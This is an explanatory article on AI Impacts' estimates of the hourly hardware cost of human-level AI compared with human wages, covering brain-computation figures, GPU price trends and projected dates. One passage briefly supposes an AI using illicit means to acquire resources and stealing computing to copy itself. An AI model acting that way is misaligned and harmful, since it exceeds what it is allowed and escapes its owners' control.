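# AI Impacts' estimates of what human-level AI would cost to run compared with human labor

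## Choosing what counts as human-level and which wage to beat

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do approximately everything a human can do. It would run on computers that someone has to buy and power, so it would have an hourly cost, as an employee does. Between 2014 and 2020, the research group AI Impacts published web pages and blog posts estimating this cost. The group took an estimate of how much computing a human brain does, found the price of computer hardware with the same capacity, spread that price over the hours the hardware would last, and compared the result with a human wage.

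Katja Grace started AI Impacts in 2014 with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, a 2021 podcast interview, she said the group breaks large questions about the future of AI into smaller and smaller ones until it reaches questions it can research, such as whether fairly good cotton gins existed just before Eli Whitney's. The hourly price of a brain's worth of computing is another question of that sort. Each answer has its own page, with the conclusion at the top and the support below. Several of the assumptions that matter most to the cost estimates are in footnotes.

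The group is smaller now than in October 2023, when AI Impacts listed four full-time staff. Its website today lists Grace as the only researcher and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, as its home. Its main continuing work is a survey that asks AI researchers for forecasts, which Grace ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In an October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, she promised the 2024 results soon. That was still the newest post on the AI Impacts blog in May 2026.

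### Two meanings of "human-level"

The term "human-level" does not specify a price. On its page about the term, AI Impacts (2014) asked whether an AI that reproduces human behavior for ten billion dollars a year should count. That is about $1.1 million an hour, more than ten thousand times the cost of a well-paid professional. Such a system counts as human-level at any cost, because it can do what a human can do, however expensive or slow it is. To count as human-level at human cost, it would also have to be as cheap as a human and usable in the same situations.

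AI Impacts used the two meanings of human-level AI for different questions. The any-cost meaning is for asking how people will respond to human-level AI, or whether such a system would use illicit means to acquire resources and cause destruction. The human-cost meaning is for asking about AI replacing people in the labor market, very fast economic growth, and legitimate AI development speeding up into an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI ever faster. AI Impacts gave no argument for this division, but the number of systems needed helps explain it. A single system is enough to alarm the public, and a rich enough owner may pay almost any price to run one. Replacing workers takes millions of copies, and employers will pay for those only if each copy costs less than the worker. This argument applies less well to illicit use, because cost still limits how far a system could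 spread. A system that costs ten billion dollars a year to run would have to steal that much computing to run a second copy of itself.

A year later Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, wrote that human-level AI at any cost could plausibly come years before human-level AI at human cost, and should arguably be much less exciting economically. She thought people often imagine the two arriving together because they have never distinguished them. She included "at least" in the title because skills develop at different rates, so a machine that has just acquired the last human skill will already be far better than people at others. For example, a human-level AI built in 2015 would have been much better than any person at arithmetic.

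That unevenness complicates a comparison with wages, since a machine with several superhuman skills may be worth more to a firm than one salary. AI Impacts made a related point using the example of a microscope. Companies already pay more for some machines than for a person, and this doesn't show that the machines have a person's abilities. Comparing a machine's cost with a wage tests whether it is worth buying as a substitute for a worker, but a firm might well buy it sooner for some other reason.

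AI Impacts' surveys use the cost of human workers as the benchmark. Respondents forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can accomplish every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". They exclude tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and consider whether the machines are feasible, not whether anyone adopts them. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the answers of 2,778 researchers from October 2023. Forecasts under this definition depend on running costs as well as ability, so a researcher who expects capable but expensive machines in 2030 and cheap ones in 2040 should answer 2040. The standard is also demanding because "every task" includes the tasks that the lowest-paid workers do, so the machines have to undercut them too.

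### Pricing hardware apart from software

The cost of an hour of useful work from an AI system depends on the price of computing and on how efficiently the software uses it. In 2015, only computing had a market price. Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, described two extreme possibilities. The brain may rely on easy algorithmic ideas, in which case the first group with enough hardware will get something about as good as a brain after a little work on the software. Or the brain may have big algorithmic secrets, and replacing them with brute force would take "unimaginable warehouses of hardware". She thought most of the possibilities lay between these, where the price of hardware is informative but doesn't determine when human-level AI will arrive. She added that if hardware passed the brain's level and nothing happened, one could rule out the view that hardware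 is overwhelmingly important.

AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) defines hardware as human-level when it can perform as many computations as a human brain at no greater cost than running the brain. It defines software as human-level when it can produce any human behavior while using hardware as efficiently as the brain does. Together, they provide human-level AI at human cost. A surplus in one can make up for a shortfall in the other, so software ten times as efficient as the brain would need only a tenth of the hardware. If cheap hardware comes before the software, existing machines could run many copies of the software as soon as someone writes it, which is called a hardware overhang.

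Most of these estimates give computing capacity in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for very large and very small quantities. One GFLOPS is a billion of these operations per second.

AI Impacts converted the purchase prices of computers into hourly costs by amortizing them, which means dividing the price by the number of hours the hardware should last. A computer that costs $26,280 and runs continuously for three years has an amortized cost of $1 an hour. This calculation omits electricity, cooling, repairs and staff. AI Impacts warned in *Costs of human-level hardware* that it might have left out substantial hardware costs.

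### What $100 an hour will buy

Reversing the same division, by multiplying an hourly wage by the hours hardware lasts, gives a hardware budget. In a footnote to its timeline, AI Impacts put human earnings at "very roughly $100/hour" and the life of computing hardware at around three years. Three years of continuous running is 3 × 365 × 24 = 26,280 hours, which at $100 an hour comes to $2,628,000, the group's figure of $2.6 million. Brain-equivalent hardware (hardware that matches an estimate of the brain's performance, whatever its price) is human-level in the full sense once its purchase price falls below that sum. The definition is based on the cost of running a brain, and AI Impacts uses the wage as a proxy for that cost.

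Counting 168 hours a week is generous, since nobody works that much. At 40 hours a week, 52 weeks a year, three years contain 6,240 working hours. At $100 an hour, that justifies spending $624,000 on hardware, and the round-the-clock budget is 4.2 times larger. The right count depends on whether the owner can find work for the machine at night. A computer that translates documents can run around the clock and do the work of 4.2 full-time translators, provided it works at human speed. At half that speed, it justifies half the budget. A computer that answers the telephone at a dental practice is idle when the practice closes, unless the owner can rent it out.

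AI Impacts also varied the hardware lifetime it assumed. *Costs of human-level hardware* spreads prices over five years, or 43,800 hours, which would raise the budget at $100 an hour to $4.4 million. Paying in advance would lower the budget slightly. An employer who discounts future wages at 10% a year would pay about $2.3 million today to avoid three years of them, instead of $2.6 million.

AI Impacts' wage of $100 an hour is high. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), an hour of work cost private employers in the United States an average of $46.89 in June 2026, of which $32.82 was wages and salaries and the rest was benefits. The total is the right comparison because an employer who replaces a worker saves the benefits too. For March 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2024) put the cost at $34.91 an hour at the median wage and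 $88.96 at the 90th percentile. So only workers near the top of the American distribution cost $100 an hour, and even fewer did when AI Impacts chose the figure in 2017.

The table shows the most that brain-equivalent hardware could cost to buy and still match each level of pay over three years.

| Cost of an hour of human work | Running continuously | Running 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| $100.00 (AI Impacts' yardstick) | $2.63 million | $0.62 million |
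| $54.00 (full-time, private industry, June 2026) | $1.42 million | $0.34 million |
| $46.89 (all private industry, June 2026) | $1.23 million | $0.29 million |
| $25.20 (part-time, private industry, June 2026) | $0.66 million | $0.16 million |
| $17.21 (part-time, leisure and hospitality, June 2026) | $0.45 million | $0.11 million |

Using the current private-industry average instead of $100 roughly halves the threshold. That change is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain, for which the estimates AI Impacts collected differ by more than eleven orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Changing both hours and pay matters more, since the budget in the bottom right corner is about 24 times smaller than the one in the top left. The bottom row is also closest to the surveys' definition, under which machines have to beat the cheapest workers at their own tasks. Many of those tasks are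 physical, so the budget would also have to cover a robot body.

### Moravec's $1,000 brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had set the threshold far lower. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) wrote that there would be no economic reason to use a machine as capable as a person until it cost less than the person, and he suggested a price of about $1,000 for its "brain". Human workers were plentiful and cheap, and he did not believe that anyone would waste a machine worth tens of millions of dollars on work any human could do when it could be working on physical and mathematical problems that nothing else could solve.

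Grace expected someone to build an AI by the time the hardware cost around $1 million. If a $1,000 machine lasts three years and does useful work for only 40 hours a week, it costs $1,000 ÷ 6,240 hours, or $0.16 an hour, and she reckoned it could earn at least several hundred times that. She allowed that working involves other costs besides a brain, "but not that many". She added that she did not understand Moravec's position well.

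She derived her $1 million threshold from a machine that lasts three years and replaces someone who costs around $50 an hour. That roughly matches continuous running, which gives 26,280 × $50, or about $1.3 million. Forty hours a week gives $312,000. So she assumed office hours for Moravec's machine and continuous running for her own. On office hours, a $1 million machine costs $160 an hour, more than three times what the worker does. Assuming office hours for both machines cuts the gap between the thresholds from a factor of 1,000 to about 300. Her objection still holds, because $1,000 is then the break-even price for replacing someone who costs 16 cents an hour.

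Moravec's premise supports a threshold much closer to hers. The supercomputer he had in mind cost about $20 million, or $761 an hour over three years of continuous running, which is too much to pay for an ordinary worker's output. But the argument gives no reason to lower the threshold by a further factor of 20,000. Competing uses don't justify it, because a computer's market price already reflects what other buyers would do with it. They count separately only for rare machines whose time an institution rations. An expensive machine could also yield more than one artificial human. Moravec expected big computers "at the factory" to do the training, the computation that creates a program's abilities, and many cheaper machines to run copies of the result.

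Moravec may have had good reasons for choosing $1,000. He was asking when computers suitable for humanlike robots would appear, and a mass-market robot needs a cheap computer. Or he may have been thinking of what researchers could afford. He held that AI improves as fast as researchers get faster hardware, and that the field would have to wait for computing power to become more affordable. In a discussion that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998) published, the economist Robin Hanson asked him whether progress depends on the median researcher's computer or on the most powerful one available to any researcher. If it depends on the median researcher's, then $1,000 is roughly the hardware price at which people can invent the software, and $1 million is the price at which using it is worth the money.

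If the two thresholds are treated as competing answers to the same question, they imply dates for affordable hardware about a decade apart. Grace estimated that the price of computing fell tenfold roughly every four years. At that rate, a thousandfold difference between the thresholds amounts to twelve years, and the corrected 300-fold difference amounts to about ten.

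## Pricing hardware equal to a brain

AI Impacts priced a brain's worth of computing with one multiplication:

hourly cost = brain performance in FLOPS × price of one FLOPS for one hour

AI Impacts gathered figures on 22 machines for *2015 FLOPS prices* and found that the cheapest cost about $3 per GFLOPS in April 2015. The cheapest machines paired CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, with GPUs, graphics chips that do many similar calculations at once. That price is $3 × 10⁻⁹ per FLOPS. Spread over the 26,280 hours in three years, it comes to $1.1 × 10⁻¹³ per FLOPS-hour, which Grace rounded to $10⁻¹³. Hardware equal to a brain that performs 10¹⁶ FLOPS therefore costs 10¹⁶ × 10⁻¹³ = $1,000 an hour.

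### Five figures for the brain

Grace used five published estimates of the brain's performance. The lowest, from Moravec (1998), *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, is based on the retina. Moravec estimated that robot vision programs need about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point in an image. The retina makes a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). He took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS. This assumes that the retina only detects edges and motion, and that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina does.

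The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be enough to functionally reproduce human intelligence. In 1999 he had estimated 2 × 10¹⁶ by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection.

The other three figures come from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), who updated the roadmap, define an emulation as a computer model that matches a brain's "internal causal dynamics" at a chosen level of biophysical detail. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels, from broad functional modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll, most participants at their workshop thought an emulation would need level four, five or six, and Grace priced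 those three levels.

| Estimate | What the computer has to reproduce | FLOPS | Cost per hour, April 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | The retina's work, scaled up to the size of the brain | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 |
| Kurzweil | The brain's functions | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, level 4 | The firing of each neuron and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, level 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion concentrations inside neurons | 10²² | $1 billion |
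| Sandberg and Bostrom, level 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion |

Two of these rows are less reliable than they look. Grace converted Moravec's MIPS into FLOPS with a formula that Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted to data on past computers, and the machines in that data differed by at least a factor of 100. The level 4 figure contains an arithmetic error. Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied 10¹⁵ connections by 10 operations and 1,000 time steps a second, which gives 10¹⁹, but they printed 10¹⁸. The corrected cost is $1 million an hour.

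The difference between matching a brain and copying one matters far more than either problem. An employer pays for a worker's output, which doesn't depend on simulating details such as ion concentrations, so the first two rows are the ones to compare with a wage. Emulation is attractive because it requires little understanding of how thinking works, since an accurate enough copy of the brain's parts should behave like the whole. Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures, by contrast, assume that someone has written efficient software. Kurzweil accepted this, and AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes him calling hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient".

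The published estimates range even more widely than the table. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOPS and warns that some don't look credible. The highest comes from treating proteins in the cell's internal scaffolding as bits that switch every nanosecond. At the April 2015 price, computing at that rate would cost a quadrillion dollars an hour.

### Counting signals instead of arithmetic

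In May 2015, AI Impacts added its own estimate, which measures how fast the brain moves information, in traversed edges per second (TEPS). In the TEPS benchmark, a computer searches a large random graph (a network of nodes joined by edges), and its score is the number of edges it follows per second. A brain can't run the benchmark, but it is a network with neurons as nodes and synapses as edges, so each signal that crosses a synapse counts as one traversal.

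AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) gives several reasons for measuring communication. In large computers, moving data often takes more resources than calculating, and the problem gets worse with size because the number of connections has to grow faster than the number of processors. The brain seems to have the same problem, since AI Impacts estimates that it uses at least 10% of its energy on communication. Signals are also easier to count than computations, because nobody knows in detail how the brain represents what it computes. Custom chips might also make arithmetic much cheaper while reducing the cost of communication less, though AI Impacts had not investigated this.

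*A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) uses inputs of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per neuron per second. Multiplying the low figures gives 0.18 × 10¹⁴ TEPS (18,000 GTEPS), and multiplying the high ones gives 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS (640,000 GTEPS). Most of the spread comes from the firing rate, which varies by a factor of 20, while the synapse count varies by a factor of less than two.

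AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS* bases its price on Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California that then held the TEPS record. Sequoia cost about $250 million, or $5,700 an hour over five years. It drew 7,890 kilowatts, which adds $395 an hour at a cheap industrial rate of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Dividing the total, about $6,100 an hour, by Sequoia's 23,751 GTEPS gives $0.26 per GTEPS-hour, so matching the brain would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. Assuming a five-year life makes this result look cheaper relative to the FLOPS prices. Over three years, the price rises to $0.42 per GTEPS-hour, and matching the brain would cost $7,500 to $267,000 an hour.

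AI Impacts found prices for five of the eight fastest machines on the benchmark. Some used only part of their hardware for the test, so the group also calculated a price that counts only the processor cores they used.

| Supercomputer | Purchase price | Cost per GTEPS-hour, whole machine | Cost per GTEPS-hour, cores in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | $50 million | $0.09 | $0.09 |
| Sequoia | $250 million | $0.26 | $0.26 |
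| Tianhe-2 | $390 million | $4.75 | $0.30 |
| Blue Joule | $55 million | $0.91 | $0.46 |
| K computer | $1 billion | $1.20 | $1.13 |

Tianhe-2 ran the test on only 6% of its cores, which makes its result look much worse. Mira has the lowest apparent cost, but its price was a forecast from an unknown source, and the money came out of a $180 million grant. If Mira used the whole grant, its cost was $0.29, slightly more than Sequoia's. AI Impacts chose Sequoia because the laboratory itself had reported the price after buying the machine.

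As a check at the other end of the market, AI Impacts priced an iPad 3, which sold for $349.99 and scored 0.0304 GTEPS. Over five years it also comes to $0.26 per GTEPS-hour, before electricity. This match is weak evidence for the price of hardware equal to a brain. Even the low estimate would take almost 600,000 iPads, and the iPad figure leaves out the cost of connecting them, which the benchmark is supposed to capture.

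The weakest assumption is probably that following an edge in the benchmark is equivalent to a spike. One of the page's authors expected the information they carry to differ by less than about a factor of two, but the group had not studied this. AI Impacts also used how often neurons fire to estimate how often synapses carry signals, which is inaccurate if neurons that fire often have unusually many or few synapses. And it ignored communication inside neurons. These problems worry me more than the shape of the network does.

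The largest benchmark graphs averaged 32 edges per node, compared with 3,600 to 6,400 for a neuron. The brain has five to nine times as many edges in total as those graphs. AI Impacts expected the cost of following each edge to rise only slowly as a graph grows.

The TEPS estimate also converts into FLOPS. The eight supercomputers delivered a median of 1.9 GTEPS per trillion FLOPS. If the brain has the same ratio, which AI Impacts had not investigated, it performs about 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS. At $10⁻¹³ per FLOPS-hour, this range costs roughly $900 to $34,000 an hour, about a fifth of the direct TEPS price. Most of the gap arises because Sequoia's FLOPS were expensive, at around $16 per GFLOPS.

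### Storage, and why the costs don't add up

Storage looks almost free by comparison. AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain* puts the brain's capacity at 10 to 100 terabytes, on the simple assumption that each synapse stores about one byte. At $30 per terabyte, AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* (2015) estimates a cost of $300 to $3,000, or $0.007 to $0.07 an hour over five years. The group's own synapse count implies a higher capacity, 180 to 320 terabytes. A later Salk Institute study, reported in Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*, suggested about 1,000 terabytes, which would still cost only $30,000, or $0.68 an hour.

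Adding the costs of computation, communication and storage would be wrong because, as AI Impacts pointed out, FLOPS and TEPS measure different abilities of the same hardware, so a buyer who pays for one also gets some of the other. A complete machine costs at least as much as its most expensive requirement. The storage price is for disks, which are much slower than the working memory that processors use while running. AI Impacts did not price a brain's worth of working memory.

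### The 2017 revision

In November 2017, AI Impacts surveyed hardware prices again. *Current FLOPS prices* gives a range of $0.03 to $3 per GFLOPS, so the cheapest hardware appeared to cost a hundredth of what it had in April 2015. AI Impacts didn't believe hardware had improved that much. At the rate of progress it assumed, prices would have fallen only about fourfold. It attributed the discrepancy to "error and noise" and kept its old estimate of $3 as the upper limit.

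Changes in method explain part of the difference. The 2015 prices covered a GPU and a CPU and used measured performance. The 2017 prices covered only the GPU and used theoretical maximum performance, which AI Impacts thought could be ten times too high. But the 2015 figure was probably also wrong. AI Impacts later added a note to the 2015 page saying that prices appeared to have been below $1 per GFLOPS since 2008. In a 2008 footnote, Sandberg and Bostrom had mentioned a debate about whether consumer GPUs cost around $0.20 per GFLOPS. At that price, hardware matching Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power would have cost $76 an hour, rather than Grace's $1,000.

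At 2017 prices, hardware that performs 10¹⁶ FLOPS, Kurzweil's estimate for the brain, cost between $300,000 and $30 million, or about $11 to $1,140 an hour when spread over three years. AI Impacts' benchmark of $100 an hour falls inside that range, so we can't tell from its price data whether this hardware was already cheaper than a well-paid worker.

The hourly prices at the top of AI Impacts' 2017 page are ten times too low, so anyone repeating the calculation should start from the purchase prices. The page lists $1.1 × 10⁻⁷ to $1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per GFLOPS-hour, but dividing the purchase prices of $0.03 and $3 per GFLOPS by 26,280 hours (three years) gives $1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and $1.1 × 10⁻⁴. With the printed figures, the same brain would seem to cost between $1.10 and $110 an hour.

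### What the hardware prices leave out

The FLOPS prices exclude electricity, which AI Impacts estimated at 13% of the hardware cost over three years for both an Intel processor and the Titan supercomputer. That estimate assumes electricity costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 20 cents, which the group elsewhere took as the prevailing American price, electricity would cost about half as much as the hardware. Other components also add to the cost. A complete server cost $30,000, while the four processors inside it cost $22,000.

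Staff and buildings are harder to price. AI Impacts found one presentation suggesting that a large supercomputer could cost more than five times its hardware price over several years. The group thought this surprisingly high and doubted that it applied to running AI, so it left these costs out. Even a fivefold increase would only raise the cost of hardware that matches Moravec's estimate of the brain from $3 to $15 an hour.

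Cloud rental prices should offer a check, since they have to cover all these costs. In 2015, renting from Amazon for three years cost $316 per GFLOPS, and AI Impacts thought a cheaper provider might charge $160. That is still about fifty times the price of buying GPUs, and the group doubted that the extra costs could explain such a large gap. In 2017 it found a gap of 100 to 1,000 times. The choice of machine probably explains much of the difference. The Amazon computer ran on CPUs, and in 2015 AI Impacts found that CPUs cost between $11 and $354 per GFLOPS to buy. Renting at $160 costs about 15 times as much as buying the cheapest of those, which leaves a smaller gap for electricity, staff, idle time and profit to explain.

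### Carlsmith's estimate

The most thorough later check on the brain figure is Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many FLOPS would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do. Assuming the right software, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He warned that the experts he spoke to may have leaned toward low figures.

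The method Carlsmith trusted most begins, like the TEPS estimate, by counting signals. In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), he multiplied 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. AI Impacts' count falls within that range. Carlsmith then allowed 1 to 100 floating-point operations per signal, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPS. AI Impacts' conversion implies over 500 operations per signal, the ratio of arithmetic to communication in the supercomputers it looked at. Those machines were built to do a lot of arithmetic, so their ratio is poor evidence of how much a synapse needs, and Carlsmith's lower allowance is the better guide.

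He also tested the range by scaling up from image-recognition programs that do some of the visual cortex's work. This gave 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS, though he called some of the inputs made up. Physics suggests an upper limit, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. A computer running on the brain's 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, and one floating-point operation can replace it, then matching the brain takes no more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOPS. The physics alone doesn't guarantee either condition, but several of the experts he consulted were confident that the limit holds. The limit makes it very unlikely that the trillion-dollar row of Grace's table is the price of matching a brain's abilities.

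Carlsmith also reports that Nvidia's V100 GPU cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOPS. That is $0.10 per GFLOPS, near the cheap end of AI Impacts' 2017 range. Ten V100s would cost $100,000, or $3.80 an hour over three years, and reach his central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOPS. At the same rate, his full range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPS would cost from 4 cents to $380 an hour.

But ten V100s could not hold a brain's worth of memory. Carlsmith calculated that this would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, at about one byte per synapse. These would cost $30 million to $300 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 an hour, so on these figures memory costs hundreds or thousands of times as much as arithmetic. An owner could avoid most of this extra cost by running many copies at once. A cluster of 3,000 V100s can do enough arithmetic for 300 brains at 10¹⁵ FLOPS each, and if all of them used the same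 stored synapses, the cost per copy would fall back toward $3.80 an hour. The saving shrinks if each copy has to learn separately, because it then needs its own stored synapses.

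## Projecting when the price falls below a wage

If computing gets cheaper at a steady rate, the time until a brain's worth of it costs no more than a worker follows from the ratio of the two prices:

years to wait = years per tenfold price fall × log₁₀(hourly cost ÷ wage)

In April 2015, Grace assumed that hardware prices fall tenfold every four years and that a worker earns $100 an hour. Hardware for Sandberg and Bostrom's level 4 emulation then cost $100,000 an hour, a thousand times the wage, so she projected that three tenfold falls would bring it down to the wage in 12 years, in 2027. Level 5, at $1 billion an hour, needed seven falls, or 28 years, which gives 2043. Level 6, at $1 trillion an hour, needed ten falls, or 40 years, which gives 2055. Hardware matching Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power would reach $100 an hour in four years, and hardware matching Moravec's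 estimate had cost less than that since about 2009.

Because the formula uses a logarithm, large errors in the prices move the dates only a little. At the four-year rate, a tenfold error in a price moves the date by four years. Replacing $100 with $46.89, the average cost of an hour of American private-sector work, adds 1.3 years. An error in the rate of price decline has a larger effect because it changes every projected wait proportionally.

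Sandberg and Bostrom had projected when $1 million would buy enough hardware for each level. They got 2019, 2033 and 2044 by extrapolating supercomputer prices, and 2042, 2068 and 2087 by extrapolating ordinary computer prices. Grace's date for each level falls between their two, which she took as rough agreement. This is weak support for her dates, since the two projections for each level are at least 23 years apart.

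AI Impacts applied the same four-year rate to its TEPS estimate of $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. That is 47 to 1,700 times the wage, so the price would take 4 × log₁₀(47) to 4 × log₁₀(1,700) years, or about 7 to 13 years, to fall to the wage. (The summary at the top of the page gives 7 to 14.) The price would reach the wage between 2022 and 2028.

Nobody had measured how fast TEPS were getting cheaper. The benchmark dated only from 2010, and top scores had risen about 3,000-fold in two years and then stalled, probably because people were still learning to run it. AI Impacts instead used the four-year rate for FLOPS, because eight supercomputers all had a similar ratio of TEPS to FLOPS. But those machines were in use at the same time, so comparing them can't show whether the ratio holds as computers improve. If communication is increasingly the bottleneck, as the group argued, TEPS should get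 cheaper more slowly than FLOPS, and the projection of 2022 to 2028 is too early.

### Where the four-year rate came from

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares four datasets: one by the economist William Nordhaus (2001), one by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), one by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber (2014), and a table on Wikipedia.

| Dataset | Measure of performance | Years per tenfold improvement, long run | Years per tenfold improvement, more recently |
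|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Standard operations, similar to MIPS | 5 | 4 (1980s and 1990s) |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | MIPS | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOPS | 7.7 | No estimate |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | MIPS | 5 | 4 (2000 to 2014) |
| Wikipedia | FLOPS | 4 | 3 (1997 to 2015) |

The recent figures agree well, but they are not four independent measurements. Nordhaus relied heavily on data that Moravec had collected, as did Muehlhauser and Rieber. Only Muehlhauser and Rieber's dataset and Wikipedia's run past 2002. Muehlhauser and Rieber's seems to cover only CPUs, and its performance per dollar appears to drop sharply in the last few years. AI Impacts called Wikipedia's "dubious" after trying for half an hour to verify its 2015 entry without success.

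The evidence that FLOPS in particular were still getting ten times cheaper every four years came from a Wikipedia table that AI Impacts didn't trust. For the long run, it preferred Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 7.7 years for a tenfold drop, which rested on hundreds of early data points, compared with two in Wikipedia's table. At that rate, level 4 hardware would have reached $100 an hour in 2038 instead of 2027.

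### The slowdown

Moravec wrote in 2009 that cost reductions had slowed since 1990. Grace knew of no evidence for this in 2015, but two years later she had some, though it covered a later period. AI Impacts (2017) found that the cheapest hardware was improving tenfold only every 10 to 16 years, with no sign of a change in pace between 2011 and 2017.

AI Impacts looked at GPUs because they offered the most computing per dollar, and it used two datasets. One combined launch prices with theoretical peak performance, mostly from Wikipedia. In it, performance per dollar rose by between half an order of magnitude in eight years and a full order in ten, which implies a tenfold rise every 10 to 16 years. The other came from Passmark, a company that publishes benchmark scores and current prices. AI Impacts recovered old versions of Passmark's list of the 50 best-value GPUs and tracked the 95th percentile,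 to avoid outlier prices at the very top. In this dataset, performance per dollar doubled every 3.7 years, or rose tenfold in about 12.

Neither dataset is very good. The peak performance figures come from specifications rather than tests, and AI Impacts had checked only a few of the Wikipedia figures. It also knew little about Passmark's benchmark or where Passmark's prices came from. AI Impacts warned that its researchers had looked for errors when a result seemed unbelievable, so the remaining errors were probably ones that made results look plausible. Grace (2017) called the work a "cursed investigation" but thought the slowdown was probably real, since both datasets showed it.

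The price of level 4 hardware had to fall by a factor of 1,000 to reach a $100 wage. At the slower rate, that takes 30 to 48 years instead of 12. The table applies each rate to the 2015 prices.

| Brain estimate | Cost per hour, 2015 | Tenfold every 4 years | Tenfold every 10 years | Tenfold every 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | $1,000 | 2019 | 2025 | 2031 |
| TEPS, low | $4,700 | 2022 | 2032 | 2042 |
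| Level 4 | $100,000 | 2027 | 2045 | 2063 |
| TEPS, high | $170,000 | 2028 | 2047 | 2067 |
| Level 5 | $1 billion | 2043 | 2085 | 2127 |
| Level 6 | $1 trillion | 2055 | 2115 | 2175 |

In a follow-up, AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), Asya Bergal matched Passmark's prices for 352 GPUs to their specifications and found that prices fell at a different rate for each kind of arithmetic. A tenfold fall took about 17 years for single-precision operations, which store each number in 32 bits, and 10 years for half-precision ones, which use 16. It took 5 years for half-precision fused multiply-adds, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. Neural networks consist largely of such steps, and Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, had begun adding special circuits for them. Level 4 hardware would take 51 years at the single-precision rate and 15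 at the fused multiply-add rate.

AI Impacts suspected that half precision was partly "catching up" because designers were giving it more of each chip, which they can do only until the chip is full. The five-year rate also rests on very little data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing and AI, objected that the trend in the cheapest fused multiply-adds was based on nine data points.

Epoch AI's 2022 study used 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Single-precision performance per dollar rose tenfold every 8.2 years across the whole set, and every 9.8 years when counting only the best-value GPU of each month. The second rate is closer to what AI Impacts had measured, at the fast end of its range of 10 to 16 years. Half-precision performance per dollar improved at about the same rate as single-precision in this dataset, rising tenfold every 7.6 years.

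### The December 2017 timeline

By the time AI Impacts wrote its timeline in December 2017, it had two conflicting rates and allowed for both. The calculation is:

T = log_R(H ÷ C)

T is the number of years until human-level hardware arrives. H is the FLOPS per dollar needed by then, C is the current FLOPS per dollar, and R is the factor by which FLOPS per dollar grows each year.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
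|---|---|---|
| H | 0.4 to 13 × 10¹⁰ FLOPS per dollar | 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS for the brain, divided by a budget of $2.6 million |
| C | 0.3 to 30 × 10⁹ FLOPS per dollar | 2017 prices of $3 down to $0.03 per GFLOPS |
| R | 1.16 to 1.78 | A tenfold improvement every 16 years or every 4 |

The earliest date comes from pairing the easiest target with the cheapest hardware: log₁.₁₆(0.4 × 10¹⁰ ÷ 30 × 10⁹) = −14 years. The latest comes from pairing the hardest target with the most expensive hardware: log₁.₁₆(13 × 10¹⁰ ÷ 0.3 × 10⁹) = 41 years. Human-level hardware therefore arrives between 2003 and 2058.

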